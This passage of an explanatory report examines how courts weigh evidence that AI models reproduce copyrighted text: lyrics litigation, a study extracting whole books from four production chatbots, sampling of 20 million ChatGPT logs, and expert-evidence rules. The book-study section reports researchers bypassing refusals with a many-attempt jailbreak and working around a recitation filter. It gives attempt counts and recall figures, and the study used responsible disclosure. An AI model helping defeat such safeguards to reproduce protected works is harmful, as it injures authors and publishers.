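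At the October 21 hearing, Judge Lee asked how to "slice and dice" the case's scope, Law360 reported. She was open to fair use for mash-ups, but that would not help Anthropic defend outputs that give full lyrics on request. At the October 30 hearing, she still had no clear answers about the categories, according to Law360. An expert could make such a case easier to decide by labelling each output before counting, and by reporting the prompts, attempts and matches separately for each category.

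### Whole books from four production systems

Lyrics are short, and neither lawsuit had shown whether a commercial system would reproduce a whole book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through the interfaces the companies sell to software developers. Because the systems might change, they ran every experiment between mid-August and mid-September 2025.

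The team chose 13 books, 11 of them still in US copyright. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the results don't describe books in general. The experiment had two stages:

1. Give the system part of a book's opening, usually its first sentence or two, and ask it to continue word for word. Go on only if one unbroken match covers at least 60% of the rest of that opening.
2. Ask it repeatedly to continue, without supplying any more of the book. Stop when it refuses, announces the end, returns an error or reaches a limit on the number of requests.

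Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request, although Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted material interrupted some early runs. The team adjusted its later requests to avoid these interruptions. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused the opening request, so the team bypassed their safeguards with a published technique that takes many attempts.

### A strict measure of recall

Ahmed and colleagues scored the results with near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that the system reproduced in long passages and in the right order. A program finds runs of matching words and joins neighbouring runs if at most two words separate them. It drops anything under 20 words, joins what is left across gaps of up to 10 words, and then drops anything under 100 words. The gaps must also be of similar length in both texts. If *m* is the number of matching words that remain,

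near-verbatim recall = *m* / number of words in the book.

Suppose a system reproduces 60 words of a 1,000-word story, gets one word wrong, reproduces 50 more, gets nine wrong, and then reproduces another 30. The program joins these into one passage and counts 140 words, leaving out the 10 wrong ones. Elsewhere the system reproduces 80 words on their own, but the program discards them, so recall is 14%. The five-word matches that made up most of the coverage in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* would count only if they were part of a much longer passage.

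The score can miss copying, because the program may overlook passages that come out in the wrong order, but it is very unlikely to count a coincidental match as copying. As a negative control, the team tested *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published digitally on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models got past the opening. One control book is weak evidence on its own, but the 100-word minimum is also far above the usual 37 words.

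### Results for *Harry Potter*

The table shows the team's best run on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for each system.

| System | Attempts to bypass the refusal | Recall | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the continuation stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
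| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The team tuned the settings separately for each system to get as much text as possible, so these figures don't rank the models by how much they memorized. For Gemini, the team tried nine combinations of two settings on this same book and kept the best result, so an ordinary user might well get less than 76.8%. As with the *Times* exhibits, picking the best result does not weaken the evidence of memorization.

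The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is mainly a result of its refusals. The model recited about 3,200 words and then stopped at the end of the first chapter. When the team restarted from the opening sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, it extracted more text from the same model. The 4.0% therefore reflects the strength of a safeguard, and a lawyer would be wrong to cite it as the amount of *Harry Potter* in the model's weights.

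A percentage also doesn't show how many words were copied. Grok's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3%, but the book is so long that this came to about 3,700 words, more than GPT-4.1 produced from *Harry Potter*.

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and of two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. None of the four systems reproduced the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan.

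Even where recall was close to zero, the systems often wrote scenes with the original's characters and plot. GPT-4.1 had zero recall for *A Game of Thrones*, yet it wrote its own version of the scene in which Ser Waymar faces the Others in the forest. The recall measure correctly excludes this text because it is not near-verbatim, but a judge who compares plots and characters, as Judge Stein did with the Martin summaries, might still take it into account.

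### Newer systems

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing them, as security researchers do when they find a flaw. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot's menu. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

The companies have since released newer models, and there appears to be no comparable public test of extracting whole books from them. The old figures can't be applied to these models, because a newer model may have memorized less, or it may have memorized as much and refuse more reliably. Only a test that gets past the refusals could show which is true. The old results still matter in court, because a company can still be held responsible for copies it made in 2025 even if it has withdrawn the product.

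### What a worst-case test proves

Plaintiffs say that tests for copied text show what a model has memorized, while defendants say that ordinary users don't prompt chatbots the way these tests do. Both can be right because they are addressing different legal questions.

The plaintiffs' argument applies to whether the model is a copy, because getting past a refusal does not put a novel into the weights. The team supplied at most a few sentences of *Harry Potter*, so nearly all of the recovered text came from Claude.

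Effort still matters under the functional test that Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to adopt. Asking Gemini to continue a book is straightforward. Making 5,179 attempts to get one chapter from GPT-4.1 is much less so, and Claude's 258 attempts fall somewhere between. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Lemley was unsure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for creating a copy on request. Testing outputs can't settle which description of the weights a court should use, because the model would produce the same text either way.

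Defendants' argument that the user made the copy in the output is stronger when the tester bypassed a safeguard, because the tester worked deliberately to get the text. The Munich court accepted that a developer may not be responsible for an output that a user provokes. The argument is weak when the user made a plain request, and weaker still when the user never asked for the text. A report on a chatbot should therefore separate the results obtained with and without a bypass.

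A worst-case test is well suited to judging whether safeguards were good enough, because it measures how much work it takes to defeat them. Ahmed and colleagues note that perfect safeguards may be infeasible, so the standard may have to be reasonable best efforts. On this book, GPT-4.1's safeguards were the hardest to defeat, while Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request. A fair comparison of the companies would need more books and the same settings.

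The evidence on whether this copying harms the market is mixed. Getting a copy of *Harry Potter* from Claude cost $119.97, far more than the book itself. The Gemini run cost $2.44, less than most paperbacks, but left nearly a quarter of the book unrecovered. Copied lyrics are a closer substitute for the original, and publishers already license the words to sites such as Genius and LyricFind.

Neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* dealt with infringing outputs in substance, and both rulings left room for evidence of them (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). The publishers quote both rulings in their motion. The judge in *Kadrey* thought market harm would be easier to find for a model "capable of regurgitating those books", and a worst-case test can establish that capability. The judge in *Bartz* wrote of copies "provided to the public", which a court needs evidence of what users received to establish.

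The publishers also argue that market harm should not be judged only by how often the chatbot reproduces lyrics now. Under the appeals court decisions they cite, a judge asks what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. That could make rare outputs matter more, depending on which conduct the judge considers. If the conduct is a chatbot giving people the lyrics they ask for, the publishers need tests with ordinary requests. Tests that defeat the chatbot's safeguards would show the harm only if many people might start defeating them too.

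## How often users actually receive copied text

The best evidence of what ordinary users receive is their conversation logs, which usually only the company can see. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI had to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which no outside researcher had been able to study. Experts for both sides searched them for copied articles and books and, according to OpenAI, found very few.

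### How the parties arrived at 20 million

OpenAI stores tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations in compressed form and must decompress each one before searching its text, so OpenAI and the news publishers agreed to use a sample. In a December court filing, OpenAI (2025) says the publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and in August 2025 accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The publishers chose the conversations from a list that gave details such as dates but not the text.

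OpenAI then de-identified the conversations by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. In October it refused to hand over the whole set, offering instead to search for the publishers' text and produce only the matching conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery for Judge Stein, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported.

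OpenAI's concern for privacy had some substance, though the publishers called it "a pretext" in a letter to the judge (News Plaintiffs, 2025). A conversation about someone's illness or immigration status is still private after a program has removed the name. OpenAI also pointed out that two *Times* reporters identified one of the 650,000 people whose anonymized searches AOL released in 2006. Judge Wang thought that de-identification and the court's confidentiality order protected users enough. Judge Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026.

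Judge Wang also held that conversations without copied text were relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence relies on everything else people do with ChatGPT. These conversations are also useful statistically, because if OpenAI had run the search and produced only the matches, the publishers could not have looked for near-copies that the search missed.

### What the experts counted

OpenAI published the results on September 4, 2026, when it asked for summary judgment. The publishers are the *Times*, the Daily News group of newspapers, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gives the counts for the publishers' articles, and a companion brief, OpenAI (2026), gives the counts for the authors' 212 books.

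| Who counted | Works | Result | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | All five publishers' articles | 24 in 20 million | 1.2 |
| *Times* and Daily News experts | Their own articles | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis's expert | Its own articles | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting's expert | Its own articles | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
| The Intercept's expert | Its own articles | 0.000002% | 0.02 |
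| OpenAI's expert | The authors' books | 14 in 20 million | 0.7 |
| The authors' expert | The authors' books | 31 in 108 million | 0.3 |

All of these figures come from OpenAI's briefs, including those it attributes to the plaintiffs' experts. Class Plaintiffs (2026), the authors' own motion, states in a heading that the models reproduce the authors' material to end users, but the public version redacts most of the text under that heading.

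If the 20 million conversations were a random sample, 24 copies would imply a rate of about 1.2 per million conversations, or 1,200 per billion, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. For the 14 copies from books, the interval is about 0.4 to 1.2 per million. The sample was not strictly random, because the publishers selected it to be representative. If they took more conversations from some months than others, an expert would have to reweight the counts before applying them to all of ChatGPT.

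The copied passages were short. The longest verbatim passages OpenAI reports from articles were 29 and 43 words long. Of the 14 passages from books, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. OpenAI says that none of the book passages exceeded 0.017% of the book, which is hard to reconcile with the longest one. For 122 words to be that small a share, the book would need at least about 700,000 words, more than twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*.

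Most of these passages are shorter than the roughly 37 words that researchers usually require as proof of memorization. Their length matters less here because the experts were counting copies that reached users, whether the text came from the model's weights or from a web page.

The percentages can't all have the same denominator. The Intercept's rate would come to 0.4 of a copy in 20 million conversations, so its expert must have searched more conversations or divided by the 95 million individual answers in those 20 million. Adding these rates together or ranking the publishers by them would therefore be misleading.

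### How large a sample a rare event needs

The music publishers suing Anthropic had a similar dispute with the company in 2025 over how many records of Claude's conversations to sample. Anthropic wanted a smaller sample, and one of its data scientists filed a declaration in support. The declaration cited an article in *The American Statistician* with the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers explained that the article was real and that Claude had introduced the errors when they used it to format the citation. The magistrate judge struck that part of the declaration and, in May, ordered a sample of 5 million records.

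The article was about margins of error for rare events, which is the right subject for such a dispute. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of about three percentage points. That is good enough for an election, but useless for something that happens once in a million conversations. For a rare event, the margin has to be small compared with the rate itself, and it depends almost entirely on how many cases turn up. If a sample contains *k* cases, then

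95% margin of error ≈ ±1.96 / √*k*, as a share of the estimated rate.

Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many conversations. The table applies the formula to several sample sizes, assuming that 1.2 conversations per million contain a copied article.

| Conversations sampled | Expected copies | Chance of finding none | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.2 | 30% | Too few copies to estimate |
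| 5 million | 6 | 0.2% | ±80% |
| 20 million | 24 | Almost zero | ±40% |
| 120 million | 144 | Almost zero | ±16% |
| 1.4 billion | 1,680 | Almost zero | ±5% |

A sample of 20 million conversations was enough for the publishers as a group. Larger samples would mainly have narrowed the estimated range of 0.8 to 1.8 copies per million, and the difference between those rates hardly matters to a fair use argument. But a small publisher needs a much larger sample. If copies of The Intercept's articles occur at 0.02 per million, a sample of 20 million has a 67% chance of containing none. With 120 million conversations, the chance falls to 9%.

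The same arithmetic applies to a test that OpenAI's expert ran on the models directly. He submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copied text in more than 68,000 outputs. This is weaker evidence of a low rate than the 24 copies are, because zero in 68,000 rules out only rates above about 44 per million. Even that limit assumes the outputs were independent, which is doubtful because there were nearly 100 for each article.

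### What would change the rate

OpenAI's expert counted only verbatim copies of articles, but included near-verbatim copies of books. The briefs give these totals without stating a minimum number of matching words. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the *Times* and Daily News, in their own motion, require a shared run of 16 words and a match on 80% of three-word sequences. That rule is for deciding which articles OpenAI copied into its training data, not for counting copies in ChatGPT's answers.

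A looser definition would raise the count, though the public filings don't show by how much. Neither of OpenAI's counts includes summaries, such as the one of *A Game of Thrones* that Judge Stein considered in 2025.

De-identification may also have hidden some copies. OpenAI delivered the conversations in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation, according to the publishers' later motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Judge Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before fact discovery ended, but the publishers say it still obscured names and their own web addresses. News articles contain many names, and if redaction removes one from the middle of a copied 40-word passage, a search for exact matches finds two runs of about 20 words and may reject both as too short.

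The conversations show what users received after ChatGPT's refusals and filters were applied. OpenAI says it trained its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and improved that training throughout 2023 and 2024. It also used a Bloom filter, a compact index that lets a program quickly check whether a phrase is probably on a list. The list held passages that OpenAI's tests had shown were prone to regurgitation. A low rate of copying therefore doesn't show that the weights contain little memorized text. The authors' expert got a 1,899-word passage from *A Game of Thrones* by using prompts designed to force copying.

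The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, and OpenAI was changing its models and safeguards during that time. If copying occurred 2.2 times per million conversations in the first year and 0.2 times in the second (invented figures), a sample with equal numbers of conversations from each year would give an average of 1.2, which matches neither year's rate. A court deciding on compensation would want to know both rates, while a court deciding whether to order new safeguards would care more about the second.

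The authors' count gives some indication of how much the choice of conversations can affect the result. Their expert searched 108 million conversations, made up of the original 20 million and two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million, that OpenAI had to produce. OpenAI had assembled the larger collection by June 2023. If the 31 copies the authors counted include all 14 that OpenAI's expert found in the original 20 million, the other 88 million conversations contained only 17, or a little over a quarter as many per conversation.

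One would expect the opposite if safeguards had improved over time. But the two experts used different methods, and the additional conversations may not be typical. OpenAI called them "non-representative" when it was trying to avoid producing them. In September it cited the low rate from the 108 million to support its own figure, without repeating that warning.

Most people who use ChatGPT are not asking about a newspaper article, so their conversations count toward the total used to calculate the copying rate without testing whether the model would copy one. According to OpenAI, the publishers and their expert estimated during the early argument over sample size that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to the publishers' works. That would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. If all 24 copies were among them, 2% to 12% of the relevant conversations contained copied text.

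This calculation is rough because the publishers made their estimate before they had seen the conversations, but it shows how the same 24 copies can support two very different claims. OpenAI can truthfully say that fewer than two conversations in a million contain a copied article. The publishers might be able to say that a reader who asks about their journalism has a several percent chance of getting some of it word for word. To test the publishers' claim, an expert would have to count the conversations about their works, and the public filings don't include that count.

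Whether the rate is calculated per conversation or per answer makes a smaller difference. The 14 copies from books come to 0.7 per million conversations, which is the figure OpenAI reported, or 0.15 per million answers.

### What the parties make of the numbers

OpenAI argues that "rare and isolated" copying cannot undermine its claim that training was fair use. It relies on *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which the appeals court accepted that Google's snippets might lose authors some sales but required a significant effect on the market. The counts are good evidence for that argument. If even one in 10,000 conversations contained copied text, there would be 2,000 cases among the 20 million conversations, and OpenAI's expert would have missed nearly all of them. The *Times* and Daily News experts, who had a strong incentive to find copying, found almost the same rate as he did. Passages of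 30 or 40 words are also poor substitutes for an article, let alone a novel.

The counts are much less useful against a claim about a particular answer, and OpenAI's briefs acknowledge that such a claim would need its own analysis. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert also examined 68 alleged copies of articles, taken from both sides' reports on the 108 million conversations. The expert concluded that in 63 of them the user could easily have seen the text's source. That helps OpenAI answer the charge that it concealed its sources by removing copyright notices, but it is no defence to copying the text.

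The parties answered each other's motions on October 23. OpenAI repeated its count of 24, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers replied that OpenAI had to prove there was no market harm, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also object to ChatGPT's use of their articles to write answers about current news. Counting verbatim passages is little help in assessing that complaint, because an answer can replace an article without repeating its sentences.

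### Deleted conversations and the sanctions motion

The publishers' more basic objection to the 20 million conversations is that OpenAI corrupted the sample. In July 2026 they filed a motion making two main accusations and asking Judge Wang to forbid OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose.

The publishers' first allegation is that OpenAI destroyed evidence. They say that after the *Times* sued, OpenAI deleted billions of consumer conversations and nearly all its records from the interface for software developers. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep everything it would otherwise delete. The publishers say that it kept deleting, and that more than a million of the conversations they had chosen for the sample disappeared as a result. OpenAI replaced these, and replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say the replaced conversations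 make up 10% of the sample, although the figures visible in their motion add up to about 9%.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of hiding its ability to search conversations. In May 2025, an OpenAI witness swore that the company had no way to search a large set of conversations for particular content and would have to build one. The publishers say the same witness admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI already had such tools. They trace the tools to Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study regurgitation that also produced the de-identified collection of 78 million conversations. Much of the testimony is blacked out, so the public can't compare the two statements in full.

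OpenAI had earlier told the court that the Giraffe analyses addressed a different question from the publishers', and that the 78 million conversations came from the same pool as the sample. In May 2026 it said the publishers had been able to inspect that collection for over a year. After the sanctions motion was filed, Judge Wang told the parties to propose a schedule for further briefs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). The motion was still pending in September, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

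The replaced conversations alone are unlikely to have changed the result much. Suppose they made up 10% of the sample and had contained copied articles at ten times the rate of the rest. The original sample would then have held about 46 copies instead of 24, or 2.3 per million, which is nearly double but still very rare.

A bigger gap is that temporary chats, deleted chats and conversations from Enterprise business accounts were never eligible for the sample. People may use these differently. For instance, someone trying to read an article without paying might well prefer a temporary chat, though there is no public evidence either way. The publishers also say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT browsed the web, which matters most for recent news. The count of 24 covers only saved consumer conversations, though none of this makes it wrong.

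The publishers want the judge to go further and treat it as established that ChatGPT's records contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work. Courts can impose such findings on a party that destroys evidence, so that it doesn't benefit from the loss. The finding would bind the jury, but it would penalize OpenAI's conduct rather than measure what users received. Meanwhile, PPC Land reports, the publishers have asked for summary judgment on copied outputs only against Microsoft. They say their claim about OpenAI's outputs must wait until the judge decides what the records can be used to prove.

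## How courts weigh research papers and expert witnesses

Judges seldom test AI models themselves, so they learn about memorization from published research that lawyers quote in their filings and from expert witnesses whom the parties pay. Lawyers wrote the earliest complaints before discovery, so they relied on published research, much of it Carlini's work on privacy.

### What lawyers did with the privacy papers

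Carlini reviews several filings that cite his papers. Some misstate the results, while others state them correctly but use them to support a point the experiments did not test.

One filing quotes a 2023 paper on image generators by Carlini and his colleagues, which says that diffusion models are "explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set". Out of context, the sentence sounds like an admission that the models exist to copy. In the paper, it is part of a possible explanation for why diffusion models leak more training images than an older type of image generator. Training a diffusion model involves adding noise to images and adjusting the model's weights so that it gets better at recovering the originals, whereas the older type is trained to make images that a second model can't distinguish from real ones. Carlini distinguishes the objective, which is the mathematical function that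 training optimizes, from the developer's goal, which is a model that makes new pictures.

Getty Images cited the same paper against Stability AI to support its claim that Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduces its training images. The claim is accurate, but the researchers had found no copies of Getty's photographs. The 2023 extraction from ChatGPT has a similar limitation, because almost everything the team recovered was boilerplate that appears on many websites. It proves that ChatGPT can leak training data, as the team set out to show, but it gives a novelist little basis for a lawsuit.

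The TechnoLlama legal blog post *Persistence of memorization* blames copyright owners for most of the misuse of memorization research and advises readers to be suspicious of anyone who bases a copyright argument on the 2023 image paper. Its best point is that a claimant should have to prove that a specific work was copied. But the post also relies on findings that memorization is rare on average, which can't settle a claim about a specific work for either side.

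### Two ways to divide 109 images

The most instructive misuse is of the image paper's main result. The researchers chose 350,000 images from Stable Diffusion's training data that they thought the model was likely to have memorized, and generated 500 pictures for each, or 175 million in all. They counted a training image as extracted only if an output matched it almost pixel for pixel, and they found 109 that met this test. For example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a near-exact copy of a photograph of her from the training data.

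A filing that played down memorization reported this as 109 duplicates out of 175 million generated images. The two possible rates are

109 / 175,000,000 ≈ 0.00006%

109 / 350,000 ≈ 0.03%.

Carlini says the first denominator is wrong. The first figure divides 109 training images by 175 million outputs. If the model had produced the same memorized photograph in 400 of its 500 attempts, that photograph would still have added only one to the count of 109. The figure is therefore neither the share of images memorized nor the share of outputs that were copies.

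The rate also depends on how many pictures the team chose to generate for each image, which has nothing to do with the model. If the team had generated 1,000 per image instead of 500 and found the same 109 memorized images, the rate would have halved. Even if Stable Diffusion had memorized all 350,000 images, the filing's method would have given a rate of only 0.2%, which a lawyer could still have called rare.

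The second figure at least compares training images with training images, but Carlini warns against using it in a copyright argument too. The team picked images that occurred unusually often in the training data, which makes the rate higher than it would be for a typical image. But requiring a near-pixel match excludes many pictures that a court might find substantially similar, which makes the rate lower. The team was also looking for private material such as faces. Carlini thinks a study designed for copyright might have found much more memorization, but the team didn't run one, so he doesn't know. Lawyers can safely conclude from the paper that image generators sometimes memorize training images.

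### How judges responded

In a suit over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, programmers cited the 2022 study of language models to support their claim that verbatim copying of their code was becoming more likely. They needed this evidence because, in an earlier complaint, they had tried and failed to make Copilot generate an identical copy of their code, and had conceded that its suggestions were more often modified versions.

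The judge found the study unpersuasive because it was not exclusively about Copilot or the model behind it, and it did not concern the plaintiffs' code. Its one relevant remark about Copilot weakened the plaintiffs' case. The study reported that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations" and mostly did so after long prompts very similar to the training data. The judge concluded that, at most, the study showed that a user might in theory get Copilot to reproduce somebody's code.

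In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists sued several companies over image generators based on Stable Diffusion. One defendant, DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work, asked the judge to dismiss the claims. It cited a 2023 study that found only 109 near-copies among 350,000 heavily duplicated images, and argued that the model could not plausibly reproduce the plaintiffs' less common pictures.

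DeviantArt's argument was better than the one based on 175 million outputs. If the model failed to reproduce most of the images it had seen most often, it probably couldn't reproduce a typical illustration pixel for pixel. But copyright doesn't require a pixel-for-pixel match, and some of the plaintiffs' pictures might have been widely copied online. The judge refused to dismiss the suit because the study was one part of the artists' case and they disputed what DeviantArt inferred from the study's sample. When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks only whether their claim is plausible.

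The two rulings are consistent, even though the programmers failed when they relied on a general study and the artists survived a challenge based on one. Neither judge would use research on other people's works to decide what a model had done with the plaintiffs' own. Carlini agrees with both judges and advises lawyers to collect their own evidence, or at least to find research on memorization done from a legal perspective.

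### The test for expert opinions

Collecting that evidence usually means hiring an expert. Unlike an ordinary witness, who may testify only about what she saw or did, an expert may give an opinion, so US federal courts first check the basis of that opinion. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the conditions, and the side offering the expert must show that each one is more likely than not met. The table applies these conditions to a memorization test.

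| Condition | What it means for a memorization test |
|---|---|
| The witness has suitable knowledge or experience | She understands how models generate text and how extraction tests can go wrong |
| The opinion would help decide the case | She tested for something the law protects, in a model that the suit is about |
| She used sufficient facts or data | She tested enough passages from the works in the suit and reports the failures |
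| Her method is reliable | The test rarely gives false positives, and another expert could repeat it |
| She applied the method reliably | She did not change the scoring rule after seeing the results or leave source text in the prompt |

Lawyers call a challenge under this rule a Daubert motion, after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. The Court told judges to consider whether a method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. An expert does not have to satisfy every factor.

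The standard extraction test does well on these criteria. Researchers have used it for years, and they can measure its error rate with a negative control. The rate was 0.04% in the Wikipedia experiment with 50-token continuations. A score built from five-word matches would be easier to attack, because chance and leaked text can account for much of it. An expert who had not run a control would have no good answer if the opposing lawyer asked how often her test was wrong.

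In the suit between Thomson Reuters and ROSS, the parties filed six motions to exclude experts. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2023) reduced the test for admitting expert testimony to a qualified expert, a reliable method, and testimony that fits the case. He left his ruling on the text-comparison experts for trial because he had not used their evidence in his summary judgment opinion. Judges can often compare two passages themselves, as the Munich court did with Suno's music. They depend much more on experts to determine whether 40 matching words came from the model's weights or from the prompt, because they can't tell by reading the passages.

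A judge may also admit flawed testimony and leave the other side to challenge it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, describes a ruling that admitted an expert's opinions even though he had not checked the sources cited in his report, some of which an AI had invented. The ruling relied on the "flexible nature of the Daubert inquiry" and noted that lawyers could cross-examine him about the citations. The district judge never reviewed that reasoning because she granted summary judgment for the defendant on other grounds.

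A published paper can also serve as expert evidence. In the OpenAI litigation, the authors wanted to use "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books", a paper by one of their own experts, Tuhin Chakrabarty. OpenAI and Microsoft objected, and the authors agreed on October 2, 2026, not to rely on it. Four days later, Judge Stein barred them from citing it and struck a supplemental report by another of their experts (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026). The paper was about market harm, not memorization. Nobody opposed the motion, so the judge did not rule on whether the paper's findings were sound.

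### The 50-token ceiling in *Kadrey v. Meta*

The most consequential expert evidence on memorization so far came in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors argued that training Llama on their books could not be fair use, partly because Llama could reproduce snippets of them. On June 25, 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) reports these findings about the authors' books:

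- Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models regurgitate, and could not get more than 50 tokens from any of them.
- The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests, using the Llama model most prone to regurgitation.
- She conceded that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

The judge found that Llama could not be used "to read or otherwise meaningfully access" the plaintiffs' books. He called the snippet argument a clear loser, a conclusion that was hard to avoid after the concession. He compared the evidence with *Authors Guild v. Google*, where scattered snippets could add up to as much as 16% of a book, far more than fifty tokens, and the copying was still fair use.

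The order describes a token as a word or punctuation mark and later gives the limit as "50 words." Fifty language model tokens are about 37 English words, so if the experts used the model's own tokens, the order overstates the limit by about a third, but no part of the ruling depends on the difference.

A more serious problem is that the limit may have come from the test rather than from Llama. In the standard extraction test, the tester asks for exactly 50 tokens, so 50 is the highest possible score even if the model could reproduce more. Two opposing experts both reported that number, which suggests that at least one of them may have used a 50-token test. The order does not give the length of the continuations, so a reader can't tell whether Llama could have reproduced more.

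The 60% is also hard to interpret. If the authors' expert had tested random passages, success in 60% of them would mean that the model had memorized more than half of the text, which doesn't fit with her concession. She presumably either chose passages that she expected the model to have memorized or tried the same few passages repeatedly. It is unclear from the order which she did.

Some better evidence appeared about a month before the ruling, when Cooper and colleagues posted the first version of their book study in May 2025, but discovery on the plaintiffs' claims had closed by then. The study would not have helped most of the plaintiffs, because it supports the judge's conclusion about their books.

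In the later version of the study, Llama 3.1 70B generated 10,000 words of Ta-Nehisi Coates's "The Case for Reparations," more than 250 times the length of a 50-token passage. Someone could read most of the essay that way, so the judge's statement about access was too broad, at least for that model and that essay.

The comparison with Google also fails here. In a footnote, the judge quoted the appeals court's warning that a "coherent block" of 16% would raise a very different question from scattered snippets. Much of an essay, reproduced in order, is a coherent block, and it is a complete argument that someone might read instead of buying the book. Coates would still have had to show that this could hurt his sales, and Meta could have answered that hardly anyone runs a 70-billion-weight model to read an essay.

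Part of the difference may come from the version tested. Meta trained its models further to stop them from outputting copyrighted text, and the judge thought this had worked. Cooper and colleagues tested versions without chat training. When a company runs a chatbot on its own computers, users get the version with safeguards. But Meta gave the weights away, so users could choose a version without safeguards.

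Judge Chhabria stressed that the ruling was narrow. It binds only the thirteen authors, and he blamed the result on their choice of arguments. He thought the stronger argument was that AI-written books would flood the market, but they had offered no evidence of how this would affect their own sales. He had a general view of how the technology might harm writers, but held that he had to decide on the evidence before him. The order therefore establishes what two experts reported about these books. A lawyer who cites it as proof that Llama can't reproduce more than 50 words of any book would repeat the mistake people made with Carlini's papers.

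### A language model as the judge of memorization

In the summer of 2026, lawyers in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* began arguing over an expert who had used one AI model to decide what another had memorized. Authors are suing the AI developer MosaicML and its parent company, Databricks, before Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco. MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3.

*Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's, reports that the defendants want the expert's opinion excluded. They argue that prompting ChatGPT about whether a model memorized works, and then "parroting" its answers, does not make someone an expert. They also point to the limitations of language models. A second Mealey's item, *Authors* (2026), reports that in August a proposed class of authors defended what appears to be the same witness, whose opinion is that the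 model memorizes authors' styles as well as their works. They said that he is an expert in training and using language models, that he easily meets a low standard for admission, and that using a model for testing is no reason to exclude his opinion.

PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) lists motions to exclude two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley, but does not identify which of them used ChatGPT. Judge Breyer will hear both motions and each side's request for summary judgment by video on December 18, 2026. In early December, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's running page on the case, *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, listed no ruling on the experts.

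Researchers call this technique "LLM-as-judge". The tester gives a language model two passages and instructions, such as a scale from "unrelated" to "copied", and the model returns a score. It is popular because it is fast, whereas a person might need weeks to compare 10,000 outputs with a shelf of novels.

An expert has little reason to use a language model to detect verbatim copying. An ordinary program can find every shared run of 50 tokens and gives the same answer each time, and the other side can rerun it. A language model may miss a match, invent one, or change its answer when someone rewords the instructions. It is more useful for detecting a close paraphrase or a copied plot, which a matching program would miss, but the expert then needs evidence that the model's scores are valid.

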